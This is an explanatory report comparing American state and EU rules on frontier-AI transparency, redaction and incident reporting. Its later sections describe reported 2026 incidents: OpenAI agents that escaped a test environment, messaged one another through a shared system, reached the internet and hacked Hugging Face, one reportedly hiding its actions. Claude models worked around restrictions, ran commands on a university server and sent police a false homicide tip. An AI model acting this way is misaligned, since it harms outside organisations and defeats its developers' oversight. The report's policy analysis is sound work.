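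The $400 million company could meet its publication duties in all three states with a few lines: its web address, a support email, the date, a list of languages, "text and code", "office work and software development", and "no illegal use". It doesn't have to disclose the break-in or the filter, have a framework, register, or send summaries of internal-use risk. It must not lie about catastrophic risk, and it must report critical safety incidents. But the penalty clauses in all three laws name only large developers, so it's unclear what would happen if the company published nothing.

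Under California and New York law, the $600 million company must already have a framework on its website. It must also have registered in New York and Illinois. On March 1 it publishes the same few lines, along with summaries of its risk assessments and their results, the role outsiders played, and the other steps it took under the framework. By April 30 it also sends New York a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models.

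The company's framework still determines whether the public learns about the break-in. If the company treats success on a simulated network as evidence of a possible catastrophic risk, the result belongs in the report. If the framework covers only attacks on power grids and other critical infrastructure, and the network test was part of ordinary product research, the company could probably leave the result out. Its customers would then know as little about the model's hacking ability as the smaller company's customers do.

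Suppose the smaller company then earns $550 million in 2027. On January 1, 2028 it becomes a large developer and needs a framework that applies to its frontier models. It doesn't have to publish a fuller report on the model it released in March 2027, because that report is due only when a large developer releases a new model or substantially modifies an old one. Unless the company substantially modifies the model, the break-in could stay private for as long as the model is on sale.

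### Models that stay inside the company

If a large developer never releases a model, its main regular disclosure about that model is a quarterly summary to the state of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. The word "any" should stop a company from sending only its reassuring assessments. But a company that made no assessment that quarter seems to have nothing to send. If a company promised in its framework to assess its internal models every quarter, it has to do so.

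In California, the company can choose a different reasonable schedule by informing the Office of Emergency Services in writing, while New York requires the state to agree to the change. The Illinois text also mentions the agency's agreement, but the sentence is worded so awkwardly that a company could argue the agency has to agree only to later updates. New York's Department of Financial Services has set a deadline of 30 days after the end of each calendar quarter, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

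Very few people will read these summaries. California and Illinois limit access to officials with a specific need to know, and New York has a similar rule. All three states exempt the summaries from their public records laws, but New York's exemption cites the wrong section of the act, apparently because the drafters moved the filing duty when they adapted California's text. New York expressly allows the supervising office to share the summaries with other parts of government and directs it to consider sending them to the Attorney General. California's and Illinois's information-sharing clauses cover incident reports but don't mention these summaries. No state has to publish anything about the summaries' contents, although New York and Illinois could include some of the information in their annual reports.

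### What companies may black out

A company may redact a framework or a transparency report to protect public safety, national security, its trade secrets or its cybersecurity, or to comply with another law. It must describe and justify what it removed and keep the unredacted version for five years. The three states' laws use almost identical wording.

No official approves the redactions in advance, and these provisions give the state no routine way to see the unredacted original. Keeping the original for five years mainly preserves evidence in case the state sues. Illinois is a partial exception because, from 2028, a large developer's auditor will be able to read unredacted versions.

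Often a company won't need to redact anything, because the law requires only summaries of assessments and results. The company can omit a detail by writing a less specific summary, and it doesn't have to announce or justify the omission. For example, if a model completed 14 of the 20 steps in a cyberattack, its developer could write that the model "completed many of the steps". If the developer instead published the whole test report as its transparency report and blacked out the number 14, it would have to explain the redaction, even though it had disclosed more.

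### How the three laws differ

The table compares the laws as the states enacted them.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, as amended) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Same thresholds; only models with a link to the state; exempts some academic research | Same thresholds; registration applies to models with a link to the state |
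| Publication duties | Framework on ten subjects (large developers); transparency report at release (all) | Same, but the framework must go into detail | Same as California, plus machine-readable summaries and the results of an annual audit (large developers) |
| Filings | Incident reports; internal-use summaries (large developers) | Same, plus a disclosure statement every two years (large developers) | Same, plus a disclosure statement every year and a redacted audit report (large developers) |
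| Supervising office | Office of Emergency Services | Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), in the Department of Financial Services | Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, with the Attorney General |
| Rulemaking power | Only to recognise equivalent federal rules on incident reporting | General, including extra reporting and publication duties | No general power; the agency sets the form of the disclosure statement and recognises equivalent federal rules |
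| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, but January 1, 2028 for the framework and audit |

The Illinois act takes effect at the start of 2027, but its duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor begin later. Press accounts often give a single start date for the whole law. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, for example, describes it as taking effect at the start of 2027, with independent audits among its requirements. The duty to publish transparency reports has no later date, so during 2027 a large developer must summarise the assessments it made under its framework, although Illinois doesn't yet require it to have a framework. Companies will probably rely on the ones they wrote for California.

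The disclosure statements in New York and Illinois are a form of registration, not a licence. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has a current statement and has paid its share of the state's costs. The statement only has to identify the company, its offices, its main owners and three contacts. A private company lists everyone who owns 5% or more of it, while a publicly traded company lists only those who own 50% or more. Neither law lets the state turn a company away because its model is dangerous. New York opened its registration portal on November 10, 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026).

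The most important difference may be New York's rulemaking power. DIGIT can write rules to implement the act, and it can consider additional reporting or publication duties if it decides they would help safety and transparency. The act's examples include providing information about what happened after a critical safety incident and sending frameworks to DIGIT. The act itself requires companies only to publish their frameworks, although The Paypers refers to frameworks "submitted by companies", which a new state research centre at Binghamton University will help DIGIT review.

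DIGIT might use this power to replace some summaries with test results, or to require smaller developers to disclose more than they do now. In California, either change would need a new law. Even in New York, though, the examples all concern information, and the act doesn't expressly let DIGIT set a safety standard that a model must meet before release.

### Training data

The lists of required disclosures in SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws don't mention training data, one of the subjects on which companies disclose least. California has a separate law on it, AB 2013. Its main requirement, according to the official digest at the start of SB 53 (in the text on GovBuddy), was that developers post documentation on their websites by January 1, 2026, about the data they used to train generative AI systems (systems that produce text, images and other content). The duty applies to systems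 released since the start of 2022 that Californians can use, and developers must meet it again before making each new system or substantial modification available. It isn't limited to frontier models or catastrophic risk, so a small company with an image generator may have to publish information about its training data even though it has no duties under SB 53. The documentation's usefulness depends on whether the law avoids the specification gap that Shen and colleagues found in many proposals of this kind.

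## What does European Union law require, and who may read it?

The European Union requires developers to record and hand over more information than any of the three American states does, but most of it goes to regulators. The rules, set out in the AI Act of 2024, apply to any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the Union's market, wherever it is based, according to the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic therefore have the same duties as France's Mistral.

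The act has one set of duties for all general-purpose models and a second set for those with systemic risk. Steptoe's *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable* (2025) gives thresholds of 10^23 computing operations for the first group and 10^25 for the second, to which the Commission can also add models by designating them. The higher threshold is a tenth of the American one. The act has no revenue test, so a company with few sales can still have the heavier duties.

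Systemic risk is also broader than catastrophic risk. The definition in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* covers significant effects on the Union market from a model's reach or from foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It sets no minimum number of deaths or dollar figure, so it might cover a chatbot that harmed thousands of users one at a time, which the American definition leaves out.

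### Four duties for every model

The text in the European Commission's *Article 53* gives every provider of a general-purpose model four duties:

1. Keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, with the results, and provide it on request to national authorities or the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.
2. Give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and can't do, and to meet their own legal duties.
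3. Have a policy for complying with copyright law, including a way to respect rights holders who have opted out of text and data mining.
4. Publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training, following the AI Office's template.

Only the fourth duty, the training-data summary, requires the company to publish anything. The company must also have a copyright policy, but the article doesn't require it to publish one. The Commission's July 2025 template for the summary calls for a list of the largest public datasets a developer used and the top 10% of the web domains it scraped, by amount of content taken. That is much more than Anthropic disclosed in its September 2026 system card. A newspaper could learn from such a summary that a developer had scraped its site heavily, but not which articles it took.

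Developers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties if they publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary. The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk.

### Extra duties for the most capable models

Article 55 applies only to models with systemic risk. Providers must evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. They must also "assess and mitigate" systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, release or use, according to the text reproduced in RGPD's *Article 55*. They must report serious incidents and protect the model and its physical infrastructure from attackers. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* also lists a duty to notify the Commission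 that such a model exists.

Article 55 goes further than SB 53 because it requires a company to reduce the risk regardless of what the company has promised in its own documents. But the article is short and doesn't specify how much risk is too much or what makes an evaluation good. For that, companies and regulators mostly rely on a code of practice.

### One form, three kinds of reader

Thirteen independent experts wrote the code, with input from more than 1,000 companies, academics, campaigners and others, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Two of the code's three chapters, on transparency and copyright, cover Article 53, and the third, on safety and security, covers Article 55.

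The core of the transparency chapter is the Model Documentation Form, a template that developers can fill in for each model. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) marks every item on the form for one or more of three readers: the AI Office, national authorities, and "downstream" companies that plan to build the model into their own products. The table gives some examples.

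| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | Figure to two significant digits | A range, such as 500 billion to 1 trillion | The same range |
| Computing used in training | Figure to two significant digits | Order of magnitude | Nothing |
| Length of training | Days elapsed, and days of chip use | A range, such as three to six months | Nothing |
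| Amount of training data | Figure to two significant digits | Figure to one significant digit | Nothing |
| Types of data source, such as web crawling or user data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Energy used in training | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Hardware needed to run the model | Nothing | Nothing | Yes |

The AI Office can get the most detailed answers, including the training-compute figure that no document under California's law has to contain. Downstream companies get what they need to install and run the model, but less information about how the developer made it. A company that wants to build a medical assistant, for example, would learn from the form that the training data included web pages and how the developer cleaned them, but not how much of the data concerned healthcare or which languages it was in. Only the authorities receive the description of the data's subjects and languages. The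 company could ask for more, and the developer would normally have 14 days to supply whatever the company needed to understand the model's limitations.

Developers provide the downstream items without waiting for a request. They don't send the rest to anyone until the AI Office asks, either for its own work or on behalf of a national authority. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, and can cover only items strictly necessary for the task. The AI Office might therefore never see most of the items for a model that hasn't caused concern. Developers must keep old versions of the documentation for 10 years, so the AI Office can still review them later.

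The public has no right to see any of the form. Oliver and Bommasani only encourage companies to "consider" whether they can publish some or all of it. The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, objected to this in *Can the EU Code of Practice improve AI transparency?* and proposed requirements for public reporting. A company could publish the contact address for requests and the training-data summary, and keep the rest of the form private.

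### The safety framework and the model report

The safety and security chapter is more demanding. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires two main documents: a framework for the company's overall risk management and a report on each model.

The framework resembles the ones companies already publish, but the code adds constraints. The risk tiers a company sets for each danger must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached. The company must estimate when its models will exceed the highest tier they have reached so far. It must also justify its criteria for acceptable risk, and Stelling and colleagues found every company's framework weak in this area.

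A signatory may develop, release or use a model only if it determines, under the criteria it has set, that the systemic risks are acceptable, with a safety margin for errors in its tests. If they aren't, it has to add safeguards and assess the model again, and hold back or withdraw the model if necessary. This is a limit on conduct, and the American state laws have no equivalent. The limit is weaker because the company writes and applies the criteria itself, but the AI Office can question criteria that look too lenient. It receives the whole framework, without redactions, within five business days of the company approving it. Updates arrive on the same schedule with a change log giving reasons, so a company that dropped a threshold would have to explain why to the regulator.

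The model report contains the evidence for a particular decision. Among other things, the company must give the AI Office:

- a detailed justification for why the risks are acceptable, and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail;
- all test results relevant to the systemic risks, with an account of how the company ran and scored the tests;
- at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and more if the AI Office asks;
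- the safeguards, how they meet the code's requirements, and their limitations;
- any available reports from outside evaluators and security reviewers;
- a high-level account of how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months, and how more advanced models may differ.

The conditions for failure are close to what Mowshowitz wanted when he asked Anthropic which score would have changed its mind. Random selection of the samples also matters, because a company choosing its own examples could pick flattering ones. An official can use the samples to check whether a model that "failed" a biology test was unable to answer or refused to.

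The AI Office should have the report by the time the model goes on the market. If the office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can send the full report up to 15 business days later, as long as it promptly sends an interim version with its reasons for proceeding. Companies must update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when a model hasn't changed. They must report serious incidents separately, with the first report due within two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

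### What reaches the public

The Safety and Security Chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires companies that sign it to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risk. The summary of a model report must include high-level descriptions of the risk assessment results and the safeguards. Companies can remove material that would weaken a safeguard or reveal sensitive commercial information. They don't need to publish a summary for a model that counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed.

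In the earlier example, a model completed 14 of the 20 steps in a cyberattack. If the test was relevant to a systemic risk, the AI Office would get the number, the method and a sample of the model's attempts. The public might read that the model had "completed many of the steps", as it might in California, or it might get nothing if the company concluded that publishing a summary wasn't necessary. The company makes that judgement first. California's law gives the public a firmer right to a summary, but the European code lets a regulator see much more of the evidence. A company that sells in both places has to satisfy both, so Europeans can also read its Californian disclosures.

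It is less clear how the rules apply to models that never leave the company. The company's framework must take account of models it is developing or using, and its report on a released model must cover that model's use in developing other models. But the full report is due only when a model goes on the market, so a company could use a model internally indefinitely without having to produce one.

### Who signed

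Kroet (2025) reported on August 1, 2025 that 26 companies were among the first to sign the code of practice, including Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* now lists 21 signatories, including Anthropic and Mistral. An earlier copy of the page listed 28. Since then, eight small organisations, none of them major developers, have dropped off the list and one has joined, with no reason given on the page.

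xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It said in July 2025 that other parts of the act and the code would be bad for innovation, and called the copyright provisions an overreach. Meta refused to sign at all. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the act. The American government objected as well: Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that it accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Alibaba and DeepSeek aren't on the list either.

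Articles 53 and 55 of the act apply whether or not a company signs the code, so Meta's refusal to sign doesn't exempt it. A company outside the code must demonstrate "alternative adequate means" of compliance, which the Commission assesses. xAI has to do this for transparency and copyright. Signatories can use the code to show compliance, and the Commission promises them a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty. When setting a signatory's fine, the Commission must take the company's commitments under the code into account. Bertuzzi reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

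The code's detailed rules have less force than the act, even for companies that signed the code. Under the code's own terms, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Only harmonised European standards, which are officially recognised technical standards, can give a company a legal presumption that it has complied. Breaking a commitment under the code is not automatically an offence either. The Commission would have to show that the company had also infringed the act, and the company could argue that it had met the act's requirement in some other way.

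### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them for the first year. For models released before the duties began, companies have until August 2, 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

The European Commission's enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission says it can demand information and access to a model to evaluate it, require safeguards, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, 3% would be $600 million, while California's limit is $1 million per violation. A company can be fined for breaking Article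 53 or 55, supplying misleading information, or refusing access to a model.

Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), officials or the independent experts they appoint can ask for source code, model weights and every level of access that the company's employees have. The Commission can make the company switch off logging that would track what these evaluators do. In urgent cases, it can block a model's release before opening formal proceedings if it finds an apparent infringement and a risk of serious damage.

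The AI Office has so far preferred to talk with companies, describing "technical compliance dialogues" as its first tool of choice and keeping its formal powers in reserve. It also runs a confidential channel for insiders who want to report violations, and it can consult a scientific panel of 60 independent experts. But it may have too few staff of its own to check a model report, even if it receives the full document. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the group Pour Demain, which judged the planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

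The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since July 27, 2026, barely changed these rules. It delayed the act's separate rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those in regulated products, so people sometimes assume that Europe postponed the whole act. CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026) describes the main obligations for general-purpose models as generally unchanged, and the Commission's consolidated text marks no amendment to Article 53. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026) reports that the AI Office now has exclusive responsibility for supervising AI systems that a provider builds on its own model.

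### Anthropic, OpenAI and the exemption for research

The first serious test of these powers concerns models that companies were testing rather than selling. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its models had broken out of a closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude had entered the systems of three organisations during security tests. According to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*, Claude was supposed to be working in a simulation, but a testing partner had mistakenly connected it to the real internet.

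The Commission sent each company two requests for information and received their replies on November 24. It wants to know how many incidents there were, whether they affected European organisations, and how the companies have changed their risk assessments. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who said the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month, though the decision could slip to January. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had sent the requests and was assessing the answers.

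The companies have a plausible legal defence. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that both the act's scope and its definition of a general-purpose model exclude models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. On this reading, a model still being tested isn't legally a general-purpose model, so Article 55 can't apply to it.

The Commission reads the act differently. One of its officials told reporters that it wouldn't apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply once a model got out of the test environment and affected the EU market. The official said this had happened with Hugging Face. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reported the remark and called the interpretation broad, saying it could lead to the first legal clashes with the companies. Bloomberg's sources suggested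 another argument, that the incidents showed a failure to assess risk during internal research.

Each side has some support in the text. Article 55 expressly covers risks from a model's "development", and both companies signed a code whose opening principles extend risk management to the period before release. But "development" could also mean further work on a model already on sale, and the code can't widen the act's scope. The official's test also fits the act poorly, because the exclusion depends on whether a company has placed a model on the market, not on whether the model has escaped. The Commission would have a much easier case if any of the models involved were already on sale in Europe, since the exclusion covers only the period before release.

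If the companies' reading prevails, the AI Office will have little power to demand information about a model before release, when outsiders know least about it. If the Commission's reading prevails, the Commission could investigate an escape, but under the official's version of that reading it could not act until one had happened. Under either reading, the public may learn little of what the companies told the Commission, because the rules for formal proceedings bar the Commission from disclosing business secrets and other confidential information in the file.

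## Which incidents must be reported, to whom and how fast?

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union all require developers to report certain dangerous events to an authority. The state laws list few such events, and most count only if they kill or injure someone. When OpenAI's models broke into another company's servers in July 2026, California's law did not clearly require OpenAI to report the break-in.

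### What counts as an incident

SB 53 defines a critical safety incident as any of four events:

- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or changing or stealing them, if this "results in death or bodily injury";
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury";
- a model's use of "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.

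Deception is the only event on the list that doesn't have to harm anyone to be reportable, but it must happen outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". If researchers set up a test to get a model to lie to them, the result isn't reportable.

SB 53 requires a developer to report the theft of a model's weights only if the theft leads to a death or an injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of a leading model and the developer noticed the next day, the developer wouldn't yet have to report it, even though the thieves could already run the model without most of its safeguards. An injury might not happen for years, and nobody might ever trace it back to the stolen model.

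New York's amended act covers the same four events, according to a summary in *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* gives the act's wording on loss of control and deception, which matches California's. Illinois's requirements are less clear. MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI* lists unauthorized access to weights, loss of control, and any incident that signals a materially increased catastrophic risk, but does not mention death or injury. Read literally, this list would make the theft reportable within days. But it is a law firm's one-sentence paraphrase and may omit the requirement of death or injury, since Davis Wright Tremaine calls the three laws substantially harmonized.

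The EU's AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". It defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The code of practice adds serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of model weights, so companies that signed it would have to report those too. A company that didn't sign, such as Meta, could argue that the act's definition doesn't include a breach that has harmed nobody.

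In the United States, a federal bill called the FRONTIER Act would define incidents more widely than the states do.

### Deadlines and readers

| Rules | Event | Deadline | Recipient | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | Anonymised annual report from January 2027 |
| New York | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | DIGIT, in the Department of Financial Services | Annual report from 2028 |
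| Illinois | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | Anonymised annual report from January 2028 |
| All three states | Incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | Police or another suitable authority | No separate publication |
| EU code | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No publication required |
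| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | Same | Same |
| EU code | Death | 10 days | Same | Same |
| EU code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days | Same | Same |

New York's deadline is one of the main differences between its law and California's, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The difference in deadlines matters less in an emergency, because California gives developers only 24 hours to alert law enforcement to an imminent threat, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

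These reporting periods start at different points. California's starts when the developer discovers the incident. Illinois's starts when the developer learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, so a company can't wait for its investigation to finish. The EU code's starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. None of these rules sets a deadline for noticing an incident.

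A developer could satisfy the state rules with a one-paragraph report that doesn't give the incident's cause or say what the developer has changed. SB 53 requires only the date, the reasons the event qualifies as a reportable incident, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. New York and Illinois ask for the same four items. The EU code asks for much more, with updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved and a final report, including a root cause analysis, within 60 days of resolution.

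In all three states, members of the public can report incidents too, but they will have much more trouble reading other people's reports. Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* warns that the public might not have access to the reports companies send to California. Instead, the public gets the state's annual report, which combines incidents and leaves out names. Hoodline's *Illinois Puts Big AI on the Hot Seat* (2026) says the Illinois version shows the data "in broad strokes". Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, officials will find it hard to say anything specific about an incident without identifying the company.

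No state has yet published a total of the incident reports it has received, so official figures don't show whether California has received dozens or none. California's first public report on these incidents is due on January 1, 2027. Its official register entry, State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed no report filed in August 2026. New York's and Illinois's reporting duties haven't begun.

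### The attack on Hugging Face

The July incident began inside OpenAI about two months earlier, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In May and June the company was training several research models that it didn't plan to release. On May 12 an agent (a model carrying out a task on its own) left a note for other agents in a shared internal system. Agents then used the system as a message board, and by May 26 one had reached the internet, which OpenAI hadn't allowed.

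An internal team noticed some of this in late May. But the leaders who responded to a related security incident on July 5 didn't know about the message board or understand the significance of the agents' communication. Staff rebuilt the affected system, and OpenAI restarted its tests of the models' hacking ability.

By July 8 the agents had a message board again. On July 9 one of them took over an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company. On July 11 agents began running code on Hugging Face's servers to look for answers to the test. They spread to dozens of servers, took full control of one and obtained a limited amount of private data. A research model that OpenAI calls Internal Model 1 did most of this, though agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also copied some private test data into a public dataset. Between July 13 and 19, agents also broke into OpenAI's internal networks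 and gained administrator access to a research cluster.

Hugging Face found the intrusion and disclosed it on July 16, before it knew whose agents were responsible. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on July 19. OpenAI's staff connected the activity to Hugging Face on July 20, and the company told the public on July 21.

In that first post, OpenAI (2026) called the incident unprecedented and said that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable "pre-release" model had caused it during an internal test with reduced safeguards. A week later it corrected its description of the second model, which was a research prototype it had never meant to release. It also disclosed that the models had entered four accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more accounts during other tests. On August 26, OpenAI published a full technical report, and METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group,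 published their own investigation.

OpenAI disclosed its role quickly once it had made the connection. But the July post and its updates didn't mention what staff had seen in May, which came out only in August. This is probably the most useful fact in the account for judging OpenAI's monitoring, because it means the company had a warning six weeks before the attack.

### Was OpenAI required to report it?

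Three of California's four clauses almost certainly don't apply. The clauses on loss of control and on model weights both require a death or injury, and there is no sign that the agents caused either, although they were out of OpenAI's control in the ordinary sense. As for catastrophic harm, *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face found no evidence of changes to its public models or datasets, and nothing published suggests damage near $1 billion.

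Varghese wrote in *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* that the agent had tried to hide its actions. If it was hiding them from OpenAI's monitoring, that deception would support the case for reporting. But OpenAI mostly describes agents getting past controls and communicating where they shouldn't, which doesn't necessarily involve deceiving anyone.

The exception for evaluations probably wouldn't help OpenAI, because its test was meant to elicit hacking, but not hacking of OpenAI or deception of its staff. It is less clear whether the agents demonstrated a "materially increased" catastrophic risk. OpenAI's description of the incident as a "warning shot" suggests that they did, but the company could reply that the agents were after test answers and were not close to causing mass casualties. The law also applies only if the models were trained with more than 10^26 operations,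 and OpenAI's account doesn't give their training compute.

If the deception clause applied, OpenAI had until about August 3 to file. The public blog post doesn't count as a filing, although it contained far more information than the four required items. California has since sued over the incident.

New York's and Illinois's laws weren't in force. If they had been, New York's definition would have raised the same doubts as California's, with only 72 hours to resolve them. Illinois's might have covered the incident more clearly, if losing control of a model counts there without an injury. But Illinois's "reasonable belief" test would also have raised the question of whether a company learns a fact when one of its teams does or when the people responsible for reporting do. In OpenAI's case, those could have been more than a month apart.

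The EU code fits the incident best because it specifically covers cyberattacks and OpenAI signed it. Counting from July 20, OpenAI's first report would have been due by July 25. The main obstacle to applying the code is the AI Act's exclusion for models used in research before they go on the market. OpenAI can invoke that exclusion for Internal Model 1 but would have more difficulty doing so for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI distinguished GPT-5.6 Sol from the "pre-release" model, which suggests that GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the market. But GPT-5.6 Sol played the smaller part in the incident, and the Commission would have to show that this part was itself a serious breach.

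### Claude and the Philadelphia police

On October 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed unintended actions by Claude models on real websites during tests and internal use. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes several. One model ran commands on a university's server. Another submitted a real government form when it should have used a practice copy. Mythos 5 twice obtained government data normally available only for a fee. Anthropic called most of this "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping when it couldn't finish a task. It judged the real-world impact minimal and the cases much less serious than the security incidents it disclosed in July and September.

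The case that got the most attention involved Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, which Anthropic had assigned to make up and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On July 18 it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide and filled in the tip form. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near a street named on the page, although the page didn't describe a suspect. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and making purchases, but not submitting forms. Anthropic thought Claude was producing example content and wasn't trying to deceive anyone.

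Anthropic found Claude's false tip on September 28, according to the police. It told them on October 7, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026), and published its account two days later. The police found that the website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, but they still called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

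Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip and nine more to tell the police. A 72-hour deadline, if one had applied, would have cut at most six days from the 81-day total. To make companies find such incidents sooner, a law would have to require them to monitor what their models do during tests, but the state laws leave monitoring to each company's own framework.

As far as the published facts show, no reporting deadline applied. The tip injured nobody, Claude hadn't deceived Anthropic, and it is doubtful whether Haiku 4.5 is large enough to be a frontier model. None of the harms on the EU's list occurred either. If the tip had reached a detective and an officer had seriously injured an innocent man while arresting him, the EU definition might well have applied, because it covers harm to which an AI system "indirectly" leads. In California, the answer would have depended on whether a model counts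 as out of control when it does something its instructions failed to prohibit.

The university server is a closer case under the EU code, because running commands on someone else's computer without permission is a security breach, but the code covers only serious breaches. Anthropic has kept most of the affected organisations' names confidential at their request, so outsiders must rely largely on its judgement that the effects were minor. Anthropic notified each government agency involved, briefed the White House, and switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

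### OpenAI's policy on disclosing incidents

OpenAI adopted its own disclosure policy after outsiders exposed an undisclosed incident. On September 4, 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported finding about 17,000 posts by AI agents on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received some 20 edits in the previous decade. The next day OpenAI acknowledged that the agents were its own and that it hadn't told the public, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks. The article also notes that the incident doesn't fit neatly into either of the EU code's categories, security breaches and serious harm.

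The policy followed on September 16, in OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. It covers misalignment even when no one is injured, and defines the term broadly as behaviour inconsistent with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026), OpenAI gives priority to new mechanisms, meaningful changes in known behaviour, and findings that challenge assumptions about safety. OpenAI judges an incident by how much other people could learn from it, whereas reporting under the state laws depends mostly on how much harm was done.

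Any OpenAI employee can flag a case, and safety and alignment staff then investigate and decide whether to publish it. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks. OpenAI aims to publish within six business days if a case needs little more investigation and within 12 if it needs some. Complex cases, including those where OpenAI may have to notify other organisations, have no fixed deadline. OpenAI said the Hugging Face incident would have gone on this track. The state laws give a company less time to report when people are in imminent danger, but under OpenAI's policy the gravest cases may well take longest. One reason to wait is that a premature account of a break-in can be wrong or help other attackers. But OpenAI could have promised a short early notice with the details to follow, which is roughly what it did in July.

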